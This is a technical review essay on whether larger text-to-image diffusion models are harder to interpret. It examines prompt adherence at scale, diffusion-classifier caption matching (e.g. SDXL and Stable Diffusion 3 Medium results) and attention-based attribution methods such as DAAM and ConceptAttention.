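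The title refers to comparisons at equal sampling compute. One step of the 5-billion-parameter model takes about five times as much compute as a step of the original 866-million-parameter design, so the larger model gets far fewer steps for the same compute. Mei and colleagues found that smaller models often had better FID under this constraint. This doesn't show that larger models follow prompts less well.

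Li, Zou and colleagues trained U-Nets of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters with the same pictures, autoencoder, text encoder and training settings, and measured prompt adherence with TIFA on 4,081 prompts. SDXL's 2.4-billion-parameter U-Net scored 0.84, clearly higher than Stable Diffusion 2's 0.9-billion-parameter U-Net, which scored 0.80 after 250,000 steps. Adding either channels or attention blocks to SDXL's design raised the score. Adding both, for a total of 4.1 billion parameters, was little better than adding just one.

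Size was not the only influence on the scores, and perhaps not the main one. A version of SDXL's U-Net with 0.4 billion parameters beat the Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net, which is twice as large. Machine-written captions raised the Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net's score from 0.810 to 0.835 with no change in its size. They also raised ImageReward, the preference predictor, from 0.345 to 0.524, but FID worsened slightly, from 17.9 to 18.9, so whether the captions improved image quality depends on the measure used.

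Transformers show the same flattening at larger sizes. Li, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained three designs of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters under matched conditions:

- PixArt-α, which uses cross-attention, improved with size, but even at 3 billion parameters it did not catch up with the 0.9-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net in the same number of steps.
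- LargeDiT, which also uses cross-attention, matched that U-Net at 1.7 billion parameters, with a TIFA score of 0.80, and passed it at 2.9 billion. It improved up to 4.4 billion, but at 7.6 billion it did about as well as at 4.4 billion.
- U-ViT, which puts text and image positions in one sequence, matched SDXL's U-Net at 2.3 billion parameters. Versions with 3.1 and 3.7 billion were not significantly better.

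The plateau might reflect a limit of the models, but it could also come from the test or the training data. TIFA relies on an image-reading model whose mistakes keep even a perfect generator from scoring 1. When Li, Lal and colleagues increased the training set from 250 million to 600 million images, scores rose for every model design they trained on the larger set.

None of these series shows a clear drop in prompt adherence as models grow, and Esser and colleagues' GenEval scores also rose with depth. This is strong evidence against version (a) as a causal claim, at least up to about 8 billion parameters.

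U-ViT lacks the fixed word vectors that make cross-attention maps easier to read. Li, Lal and colleagues suspect that this is why it scales better, because its blocks in effect continue the text encoder's work. In support, they found that also training the text encoder helped the cross-attention models and a small U-ViT but did little for a large U-ViT. If they're right, fixed word vectors may make a model easier to interpret but reduce its prompt adherence somewhat. SDXL's U-Net did well with fixed word vectors, though, so this loss isn't inevitable.

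### Blending two prompts

In an appendix, Mei and colleagues report a test that they describe as one of interpretability. They took the text encoder's vectors for two prompts, A for an old computer and B for a fancy mobile phone, and gave each model the mixture

αA + (1 − α)B

for several values of α between 0 and 1. Larger models produced more coherent pictures in between. At one mixture, the 2-billion-parameter model drew a tablet computer with a touch pen, a sensible compromise between a computer and a phone.

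The evidence is thin: one pair of prompts, which the researchers judged by eye. It's also unclear what coherent intermediate pictures have to do with interpretability. They suggest that a larger model better handles text vectors that no real prompt would produce. But every picture along the way could look sensible while the content jumps unpredictably from a computer to a tablet to a phone. A better test would have people predict the picture at a given α, or measure whether equal steps in α change the picture by similar amounts. Even that would describe the model's behavior without explaining its internals.

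### Stable Diffusion 1.5 against 2.1

Kim and colleagues found an apparent counterexample when they compared the contents of generated and real pictures. They chose 30 attributes that appear often in COCO captions, such as "plate", "group" and "person", and used a modified CLIPScore to measure how strongly each attribute appears in each picture. Their version subtracts the average image vector and the average text vector before taking the cosine, which spreads the scores out. Each attribute then has one distribution of strengths for the real pictures and another for the generated ones. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, averaged over the attributes, and it is zero when they match. A second score makes the same comparison for pairs of attributes, so it can detect babies with beards even when babies and beards each appear about as often as they should.

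Stable Diffusion 2.1 reportedly has a better FID than 1.5, but the attributes in 1.5's images were much closer to those in the real pictures. For single attributes, the gap from the real pictures was 24.4 × 10⁻⁷ for 1.5 and 48.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 2.1. For pairs of attributes, it was 60.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 106.9 × 10⁻⁷. Both models tended to leave things out, and 2.1 had particular trouble with scenes of several people. The captions often described such scenes, so the result partly reflects prompt adherence.

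This comparison is a reason not to treat a better FID as a sign of better adherence. It isn't evidence about size, because the two U-Nets are almost equally large. The difference in text encoders may also have affected the measurement, since the adherence score relies on CLIP and only 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP to encode prompts. Repeating the comparison with a different image encoder would show whether this gave 1.5 an advantage.

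### Loss of variety

Larger models do seem to lose some variety. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, gave 12 models prompts such as "a cookie in a bakery", which leave the cookie's shape open, and had GPT-4o identify the shape in each picture. They scored variety as

H / log₂ K

where K is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread over them. With two possible shapes, an even split scores 1, while 98% round and 2% square scores 0.14. Across the 12 models, variety fell as size rose, with a correlation of −0.7.

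Much of that correlation may come from other differences between the models. SDXL scored 0.59, while SDXL-Turbo, a version of the same network that needs far fewer sampling steps, scored 0.52. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has a smaller image network than SDXL but scored only 0.47, the same as Flux. The fairest comparison is between three sizes of one model, DeepFloyd IF, which scored 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61 from smallest to largest. Rassin and colleagues also calculated variety within single prompts, where the three sizes scored 0.49, 0.47 and 0.46. The standard errors for those scores are below 0.001, so the decline within the family is probably real, but small.

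Rassin and colleagues trace much of the uniformity to training captions that don't mention such details. If most pictures captioned "cookie" show round ones, a model can learn that "cookie" means a round cookie. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that real photographs are more varied than images generated by SDXL, PixArt and U-ViT models, even for the same captions.

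Better adherence may also come with some loss of variety. *DIMCIM* (2025) reports that larger models, including Flux, vary an attribute less when the prompt leaves it open, but are more likely to show it when the prompt names it. Stronger guidance has the same two effects on a single model, so in a comparison at default settings, a difference in guidance can look like an effect of size. Using the same guidance for every model can also favor some models, because Mei and colleagues found that the best guidance strength for FID varies with model size and the number of steps.

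Image features are harder to trace to words in the prompt when a model's images look alike. If nearly every cookie is round, the roundness appears even when no word in the prompt describes shape, and an attribution method can link it only to the word "cookie".

### When the system rewrites the prompt

In many current systems, a language model expands the user's prompt before passing it to the image network. Others, such as Bagel, can reason in text before generating the image. Adherence tests compare the image with the user's original prompt, so they measure the language model and the image network together.

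A language model that rewrites prompts can account for much of an image generator's prompt-adherence score. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of pictures that met all the hard requirements rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, although the image model stayed the same. On prompts that require a calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, the share rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. A language model can choose the number on each die and write it into the prompt, so the image model only has to draw the dice. But on spatial and three-dimensional prompts, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A different rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall.

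Rewriting prompts can also change how much size appears to matter. In Kamath and colleagues' human scores, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large beats the smaller Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by 1.8 points with GenEval's original prompts and by 6.9 points with rewritten ones. Perhaps the larger model makes better use of detailed instructions. Researchers comparing models of different sizes should therefore give every model the same text and score the images against both the user's prompt and the text the image network received.

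When a language model rewrites the prompt, tracing a picture back to what the user typed takes two steps. Suppose the user types "a cat on grass" and the language model changes it to "a fluffy orange tabby on a sunlit lawn". A perfect attribution method would connect the orange fur to the word "orange", but someone would still have to explain why the language model added that word. If the cat is missing from the picture, the language model may have dropped it or the image network may have failed to draw it, and it's impossible to tell which from the picture alone.

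GPT-6 Astra, a coding model that draws by writing programs, met all the hard requirements on 40.5% of Hu and colleagues' prompts, against 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, the best image model they tested. Drawing with code also makes pictures partly easier to interpret, because an investigator can find the line that drew a particular shape. Why the model wrote that line is still as hard to explain as anything else a language model does.

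## Testing whether a generator can match captions to images

Adherence tests generate a picture from a prompt and check whether the two match. Researchers can also start with an existing picture and use the generator's noise estimates to pick the caption that fits it from several options. This doesn't require a second model to judge the result. A high score doesn't explain how the network connects words to image content, but a low score means that this method can't recover the connection from the noise estimates. The test is relevant to the claimed tradeoff because Stable Diffusion XL, which is larger and makes better pictures than its predecessors, did worse on it than they did.

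### Using the training loss as a score

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, call their version of the method a diffusion classifier. It needs no extra training:

1. The autoencoder turns the picture into a latent grid.
2. The program picks a timestep t and adds that much random noise ε to the grid.
3. The network estimates the noise once for each candidate caption.
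4. The program computes the squared error of each estimate.
5. After repeating this with other timesteps and noise, it picks the caption with the smallest average error.

For a caption c and N samples of timestep and noise, the average error is

e(c) = (1/N) Σ ‖ε_i − ε_θ(z_i, t_i, τ(c))‖²

where z_i is the grid after adding noise ε_i at timestep t_i. This is the training loss for a single picture. A correct caption tells the network something about the picture under the noise, which helps it separate the two. More formally, a lower loss corresponds to a higher lower bound on the picture's probability given the caption. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, the caption with the smallest error is therefore approximately the most probable one.

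The random noise affects the error far more than the caption does, so Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues use the same noise samples for every caption. The difference in error between two captions then varies much less than either error alone.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 on Winoground, whose paired captions use the same words in a different order, such as a mug in grass and grass in a mug. The classifier matched both captions in a pair correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 25% for guessing. Stable Diffusion 2.0 takes its text encoder from the same OpenCLIP model, so the researchers attribute the improvement to how the generator connects words to image content.

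Choosing among pictures for a given caption is harder. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, found that the plain error does no better than guessing at this, because some pictures are easier to denoise whatever the caption. Their method, DiffusionITM (for "image-text matching"), subtracts the error the network makes with no caption:

s(x, c) = e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)

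where x is the picture and ∅ is the empty caption. In this example, all the errors are invented:

| | "a cat on grass" | "a dog before a wall" | No caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat on grass | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Picture of a dog before a wall | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The lowest plain error in each row gives the right caption for each picture. But the lowest error in the first column matches "a cat on grass" to the dog picture, because its plain wall is easy to denoise. After subtracting the no-caption error, the cat picture has the lower score for that caption (−0.06, against +0.01 for the dog picture). This correction doesn't affect the choice among captions for one picture, since it subtracts the same number from each caption's error.

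On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, Krojer and colleagues had the model pick the right picture out of ten. The correction raised its accuracy from 11.1% to 61.5%.

### Stable Diffusion XL falls behind

Krojer and colleagues collected seven matching tasks into a benchmark, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 beat 1.5 on most of them. They later added Stable Diffusion XL, which came out after they had submitted the paper. It scored below 2.1 on everything except three parts of ARO, a test of relations, attributes and word order, and below 1.5 on most tasks. They had expected XL to beat 2.1, and when they checked their code, they found no bug that could explain the result.

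The result looked like evidence that the link between words and pictures becomes harder to recover as models grow.

Krojer and colleagues offered two possible explanations for XL's failure. The test may measure something narrower than general understanding of words and pictures, such as how well a model edits a partly noised picture to fit a new prompt. Or the test may be working as intended and exposing real flaws in XL that FID and TIFA miss. Only the second explanation would support the claim. To tell them apart, researchers needed to find out whether other strong generators also fail, and whether the failure persists when the test is changed.

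### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 33 tasks

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium much more broadly, on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium follows complicated prompts far better than the other two, but its matching accuracy averaged 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions.

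The average combines large differences in both directions. On VisMin, a benchmark of picture pairs that differ in one detail, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium answered 44% of the questions about spatial relations correctly, compared with 19% for version 1.5 and 13% for version 2.0. On questions about which object is present, 3 Medium scored 46%, compared with 79% and 80% for the older versions. It is hard to believe that a model can reliably draw a requested object but can't recognize it in a picture.

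### Each model on its own pictures

Jeong and colleagues suspected that the benchmark pictures differed too much from the ones Stable Diffusion 3 Medium makes, which tend to be glossy, with large, centered objects. To test this, they built Self-Bench, a matching test made of generated pictures. Each model generated four pictures for each of GenEval's prompts, and three people removed the failures. The researchers then added wrong captions. For "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", these put the meter to the right of the bear, above it or below it.

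Stable Diffusion 3 Medium chose the right caption for 89% of its own position pictures, 91% of its own counting pictures, and at least 95% of its own pictures in each of the other four categories. Jeong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between how often a model draws a kind of prompt correctly and how accurately it matches captions to the successful pictures.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is based on 18 points, one for each of the three models on each of six kinds of prompt, and some kinds are easier for every model, both to draw and to match. Subtracting each kind's average, which leaves only the differences between models, lowers the correlation to about 0.5. Some points are also based on very few pictures. Only six of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures for position prompts passed the human check.

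A model might also do well on its own pictures because they contain traces of the prompt that made them. Jeong and colleagues argue against this because accuracy was higher on the successful pictures than on the full set, but their figures don't rule it out. On position prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium chose the original prompt for 72% of all 400 pictures and 89% of the 113 successful ones, so it chose the original prompt for about 65% of the failures. Guessing would give 25%. Some of those failures were ambiguous rather than wrong, but 65% still seems too high for a model using only what the picture shows.

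Testing each model on the other models' pictures avoids this problem. These are the results for successful pictures of two objects, where the classifier had 101 captions to choose from:

| Model doing the matching | Pictures by 1.5 | Pictures by 2.0 | Pictures by 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 85% | 98% | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 57% | 63% | 98% |

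Stable Diffusion 3 Medium does far worse on the older models' pictures than on its own, so its low scores depend heavily on where the pictures come from. The older models, however, do nearly as well on its pictures as on their own. A difference in style therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and something must also make Stable Diffusion 3 Medium more sensitive to that difference.

### Reweighting the timesteps

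Much of that sensitivity involves the timesteps. The usual method weights every timestep equally, but not all of them are useful for judging the caption. Jeong and colleagues showed this by adding noise to a picture and having Stable Diffusion 3 Medium remove it under a right or a wrong caption. With little noise (t = 0.1), the two captions gave nearly identical results. With heavy noise (t = 0.96), the model replaced the entire picture. It changed the picture to fit the caption while keeping the rest only at noise levels in between, from about 0.73 to 0.93 for this picture.

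When the researchers used one timestep at a time, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored above zero at every timestep. On some images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored zero at more than half of the timesteps. Weighting all timesteps equally can therefore obscure a useful signal, because some timesteps carry none.

Jeong and colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted sum,

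Σ_t w_t e_t(c)

where e_t(c) is the error at timestep t and w_t is its weight. They learned the weights from 5% of each dataset, used another 5% for validation, and tested on the rest. To avoid overfitting, they made the weights follow a smooth curve with only four adjustable numbers. The generator itself didn't change.

The largest gain came on a task from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The task is to distinguish, for example, a gray cylinder and a purple sphere from a purple cylinder and a gray sphere. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on this task and from 30% to 42% on WhatsUp A, a test of spatial relations. The two older models gained 8 or 9 points on the CLEVR task and little elsewhere. With reweighting for all three models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did best on the real-world benchmarks tested.

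Earlier work had suggested that the default weighting did little harm. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen on ordinary classification tasks and found that learned weights improved accuracy by only about 1% on average. But a fixed method that works well enough on the models it was developed for can still make a newer model look worse.

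Learning the weights requires correctly labeled examples of the task. Jeong and colleagues also tried a simple rule that needs no labels, using only the noisier half of the timesteps, but it scored 59% on the CLEVR task, slightly below the original 63%. So the information needed to match the captions was present in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's errors, but an investigator without labels would not have known how to extract it. On these tasks, the newer model is harder to interpret if one fixed method is used for every model, but easier if the best available method is used for each.

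The evidence that the image domain is the cause is good but incomplete. Across seven datasets, reweighting tended to help Stable Diffusion 3 Medium more when the real images were less similar to the model's own, as measured by CLIP's image features. The older models did not show this pattern. But when Jeong and colleagues tried to reduce the difference directly by teaching the model a new token for each dataset's style, accuracy on the CLEVR task fell from 59.1% to 57.1%, and accuracy on WhatsUp A rose only from 26.5% to 29.3%.

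I therefore think most of the apparent decline comes from unfamiliar images and a poor default weighting, at least on the tasks where reweighting was tried.

They did not reweight all 33 tasks, so the effect on the 39% average is unknown. None of the seven was an object-recognition task, the category in which Stable Diffusion 3 Medium trailed badly on VisMin.

### What remains unexplained

The same explanation might apply to XL, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test it. One clue is Krojer and colleagues' observation that XL gave its top candidates exactly equal scores far more often than 2.1 did. Rounding could produce such ties. Diffusion classifiers usually run with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.00024 apart between 0.25 and 0.5, so errors of 0.30001 and 0.30009 would become the same number. Jeong and colleagues had to compute the errors at higher precision to avoid identical values for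 different captions. It isn't known whether higher precision would fix XL's scores.

Resolution is another possible cause. Shrinking the pictures reduced Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy on its own counting pictures from 96% to 58%. XL also normally works with large pictures.

XL's internal activity seems about as informative as 2.1's. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) compared the two as inputs to a captioning system, and XL did slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on two others. XL's activity also depended more strongly on the text it received, which makes it less likely that XL ignores captions. However, the comparison used a single layer, while the matching test uses the network's final output.

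A newer study, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026), found an even larger gap for Stable Diffusion 3. On ordinary photographs of 20 kinds of object, the model identified 42.1% correctly, compared with 91.4% for Stable Diffusion 2. The paper warns that the two models differ in training data, scale and text conditioning as well as architecture, and that accuracy is very sensitive to the choice of timesteps.

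Fathi and colleagues also found a flaw in the score. It adds up the error over the whole picture, so large objects and backgrounds count for more than small objects. Stable Diffusion 2 rejected wrong captions 95% of the time when they misnamed the largest object in a scene, but only 59% of the time when they misnamed a smaller one. A model could therefore do worse on the test because it makes larger errors on a background that has nothing to do with the caption.

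In Jeong and colleagues' exploratory test, Flux scored lower than the much smaller Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 of 14 position tasks and tied on the other two. But Flux is a distilled model, and the researchers say such models are hard to judge without guidance, which the matching test leaves out.

None of these comparisons isolates size, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 are almost equally large and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium differs from both in many ways besides size. Accuracy can also fall when size stays the same. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that further training from version 2.0 to 2.1 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 61.4% to 58.4%, nearly as large a drop as the one from 43% to 39%. They suggest that the extra training may have erased what the model learned from smaller pictures, or that a looser content filter let in too many pictures of people. A direct test would run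 the matching tasks on a series of models of increasing size, such as Mei and colleagues' 12 U-Nets, and fit the timestep weights separately for each model.

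## Tracing prompt words to regions of the image

A matching test can show that a picture fits "a cat on grass before a wall", but not which part of the picture the word "cat" produced. Version (b) of the claim is that this word-to-region attribution gets less accurate as generators grow. Researchers usually test attribution by turning a model's attention weights into a map for each word and comparing the map with an outline of the object. The scores depend heavily on how researchers combine the weights, and an apparent decline in scores for newer models came largely from using a method tuned for an older one.

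### How DAAM builds a heat map

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displayed cross-attention maps for single words in Google's Imagen and used them to edit pictures. Tang and colleagues developed the idea into an attribution method called DAAM, for diffusion attentive attribution maps. It merges all of a word's maps into one:

1. The program saves the word's map from every head, layer and timestep while the model generates a picture.
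2. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture, filling in the new points smoothly.
3. It adds the enlarged maps together.
4. To get a definite region, it keeps every point whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total on the map.

In symbols, the heat map for word k at point (x, y) is

D_k(x, y) = Σ F̃_k(x, y; layer, head, timestep)

where F̃ is an enlarged map and the sum runs over all layers, heads and timesteps. If the highest total is 50 and τ is 0.4, the region contains every point with a total of 20 or more. The cutoff depends on the map's own peak, so halving all the weights would leave the region unchanged.

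Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from 100 ordinary captions. They outlined the objects by hand and scored DAAM by mean intersection over union (mIoU). Intersection over union is the area that the predicted and hand-outlined regions share, divided by the total area they cover. With τ = 0.4, DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100 on common object classes. If two regions of equal size had that score, about 79% of each would lie inside the other.

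Marking the whole picture as the object scored 20.4, and STEGO, a segmentation network trained without outlines, scored 35.8. Mask2Former, which was trained on outlines, scored 84.0. DAAM had an advantage over STEGO because it took the object names from the prompt. When the researchers created strange scenes by randomly swapping nouns between captions, DAAM's score fell only to 60.8.

Outlines work only for objects. In a picture of people running, it's unclear whether "running" should cover the legs, the arms or the whole body. Tang and colleagues therefore asked people to rate heat maps for 2,800 words on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". After they removed words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the", six parts of speech had enough ratings. Heat maps for adjectives, verbs and nouns were rated about "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

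The ratings show that the maps look reasonable, but a rater who sees the cat highlighted for "cat" will probably approve of the map whether or not the word affected those pixels.

### Tuned and untuned models

If attention maps reflect how well a generator represents objects, a stronger generator should produce better maps. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, reported that existing methods of segmenting images with these maps often don't improve with stronger generators. They added some noise to photographs and read the attention maps as each of four generators processed them. The generators were all tested on the same objects, so none could score better by leaving difficult ones out of its pictures.

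The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC, a standard set of outlined photographs, with the models in order of size.

| Model | Image network (parameters) | All layers averaged | Layers chosen by hand | Automatic weights and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Sigma | 0.6 billion | 45.2 | – | 63.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 billion | 44.3 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 51.1 | – | 65.6 |
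| Flux | 12 billion | 55.7 | – | 70.7 |

With hand-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 equaled SDXL and beat PixArt-Sigma by 6 points. This pattern prompted the study, but it comes from comparing a tuned older model with untuned newer ones. Meng and colleagues tuned only 1.5 because they considered it impractical to tune the more complex models by hand.

The tuning consisted only of averaging the maps from layers 5 to 12 instead of those from every layer. It added 6.8 points, the same gain as moving from 1.5 to SDXL without tuning. When no model is tuned, all three newer models beat 1.5 on all five datasets in the study, including Pascal VOC.

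Meng and colleagues then replaced hand-tuning with a procedure they could apply to every model. It raised the four scores by 14 to 18 points and left their order unchanged, though Flux's lead over 1.5 fell from 11.4 points to 10.0. On Pascal VOC, stronger generators therefore gave better maps both with hand-tuning and with the new procedure.

DiffSegmenter, an earlier method designed around Stable Diffusion 1.5, did score lower when they used it with SDXL. But they describe the layer weights they used for SDXL as a workaround, so poor tuning may explain this drop too.

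Size doesn't explain the order of the models either. PixArt-Sigma's image network is about 30% smaller than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, yet it scores higher with and without the new procedure. With the procedure, PixArt-Sigma also beats SDXL, whose image network is more than four times as large, on three of the five datasets. PixArt-Sigma's large text encoder and better captions may account for some of this.

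### Automatic weights

The new procedure has two parts, weighting and rescaling. Weighting gives more influence to the heads and layers that contribute most to the model's activity.

A layer's output at each position is the sum of one vector per head, and the procedure weights each head by the dot product of its vector with that sum. A head whose vector points the same way as the total gets a large weight, and a head that adds little gets a small one. The weights can differ between positions, so one head may count for more on the cat and another on the wall.

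Layers are harder to weight because their outputs don't add up as simply. Meng and colleagues take one layer whose activity is known to separate objects well, and calculate how similar its vectors are at every pair of positions. They compare this pattern with each layer's self-attention, the attention between image positions. The closer the match, the more weight they give that layer's word maps. This assumes that a layer whose self-attention separates objects also has useful word maps, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed.

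How much each part of the procedure helps depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, weighting the heads alone added 0.5 points, weighting the layers alone added 7.8, and rescaling alone added 8.3. On SDXL, weighting the heads alone added 5.0 points, weighting the layers 0.2, and rescaling 0.3. All three together added 14.5 points on SDXL, far more than the separate gains' total of 5.5. A researcher who tested each change separately on SDXL might have concluded that weighting the layers and rescaling were useless.

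### Rescaling the weights

At each position, the words share the attention weight with special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the prompt, and one of these tokens usually gets most of it. Meng and colleagues found that this token tends to get more weight in the background than on prominent objects, so words such as "grass" lose weight where they should score highest.

Here are some invented weights at two positions in the picture of a cat:

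| Position | Special token | "cat" | "grass" | "wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the grass | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| On the cat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The right word has the highest weight of the three at both positions, so picking the word with the highest weight would work here. This method often fails in real pictures, because a word for a prominent object can have high weights almost everywhere. Segmentation methods therefore rescale each word's map to run from 0 to 1 before they compare words. Rescaling relies on comparing the same word's weights at different positions, and here the weight on "grass" is higher on the cat (0.15) than on the grass (0.12).

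Rescaling drops the special token and divides each remaining weight by the total for the content words. That total is 0.20 on the grass and 0.60 on the cat, so the new values for "grass" are

0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 on the grass

0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 on the cat.

"Grass" now correctly scores higher on the grass. "Cat" still scores higher on the cat (0.67 against 0.25). Within a single head, the same division would also undo the dilution that joint attention causes.

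The investigator still has to make some decisions. Meng and colleagues chose a timestep and a reference layer for each model, and had to find out which token was absorbing the weight. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is the opening token of the prompt, and in PixArt-Sigma and Flux it is the closing token. In SDXL the opening token has a weight of exactly zero, and unimportant words and padding absorb the weight instead. Someone who removed the opening token in SDXL, as they would in Stable Diffusion 1.5, would change nothing and might blame the model for the distortion that remained.

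The procedure also requires a list of the objects in the photograph, because stretching gives every word a peak of 1, even a word for something that isn't there. The researchers had GPT-4o make the lists and used the same ones for all four models. None of the models found a very small person in a crowded scene, perhaps because the autoencoder compresses such details too much.

### A flat result from G4Seg

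In *G4Seg*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference between generators. Their method scored 71.8 on Pascal VOC with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 72.0 with 2.1 and 72.0 with SDXL. At first sight, SDXL's network, which is three times as large, seems neither easier nor harder to trace.

However, the generator has very little influence on these scores. G4Seg starts with a rough outline from another method, which already scores 70.8. It adds noise to the photograph, has the generator remove the noise while pushing its attention toward the rough outline, and compares the result with the original. Each point in the result is matched to the most similar point in the photograph, and the new outline is a blend:

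new value = 0.9 × own value + 0.1 × matched point's value.

Because so much of the original outline is preserved, even a large difference between generators might not show. Changing the method affected the score more than changing the model did. The score rose from 72.0 to 74.1 when Zhang and colleagues replaced their way of imposing the outline with ControlNet, an added network that steers a generator with an image. The paper is also inconsistent about SDXL, since its limitations section says the team did not run that model.

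### Choosing among the heads

DAAM weights all heads equally, although some may be barely relevant to a given word. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find the relevant heads. They chose 34 concepts, such as animals, colors and materials, with ten example words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 2,100 images, they checked which concept's word received the most attention in each head at each timestep, and gave that concept a point for that head. They treated a head with many points for a concept as relevant to that concept.

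A follow-up, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), built heat maps from the 30 heads, out of 128, that were most relevant to animals. On 100 pictures of single animals, these maps scored 77.7 with τ = 0.4, compared with 75.4 for DAAM. Maps from the 30 least relevant heads scored 61.7.

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is convincing, but the improvement over DAAM is less convincing. The score was 70.0 with 20 heads and 74.1 with 40, both below DAAM at the same cutoff. The researchers picked 30 heads because that number did best on this set of pictures, so part of the 2.3-point gain may not carry over to other pictures. The reference outlines also came from a segmentation model, not people.

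Selecting heads can still reveal differences that an average hides. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the animal heads highlighted only the rodent, the electronics heads highlighted only the device, and DAAM highlighted both. The DAAM map alone shows that the word produced two objects, but not that different heads associated it with different objects.

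If larger models divide the work among more heads, choosing the right heads could matter more as models grow. SDXL has about 1,300 cross-attention heads, ten times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 2024 paper extended its scoring to SDXL and found that the heads still corresponded to concepts, but the 2026 comparison with DAAM covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Methods for joint attention

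In models such as Flux, a researcher can get attention maps only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the image. *ConceptAttention* solves this by passing extra words through the network alongside the prompt. The extra words attend to the image positions and to one another, but the image positions never attend to them, so the image stays the same.

The method also reads a different quantity. Instead of the attention weights, it compares what the attention operation puts out for each image position with what it puts out for each extra word. If o_x is the output at an image position and o_c the output for a concept, the score is

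softmax(o_x · o_c)

with the softmax taken over the concepts. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one object, this scored 71.0 mIoU with Flux, compared with 59.9 for the attention weights of the same model. The network and the photographs were the same in both cases, so the 11 points come entirely from the measuring method.

The paper also ran DAAM on two older models:

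| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one object class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The same method does much better on SDXL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 2. Plain attention weights do slightly worse on Flux than on SDXL for photographs with one kind of object, but much better for photographs with several. With the method designed for joint attention, Flux has the best score in every column. These results contradict version (b) if we use the best available method for each model, but are mixed if we use plain attention maps for all of them.

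The comparison may somewhat favor Flux, the newer model, because the researchers tuned the amount of added noise by testing ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation itself.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) found the opposite trend among joint-attention models. It used attention weights from the single block where they follow objects best. On Pascal VOC without the background class, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 89.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 86.1 and Flux, the largest, scored 83.1. The order was the same on the other four datasets. On ADE20K, which has more complex scenes, the scores fell from 34.2 to 30.7 to 23.9.

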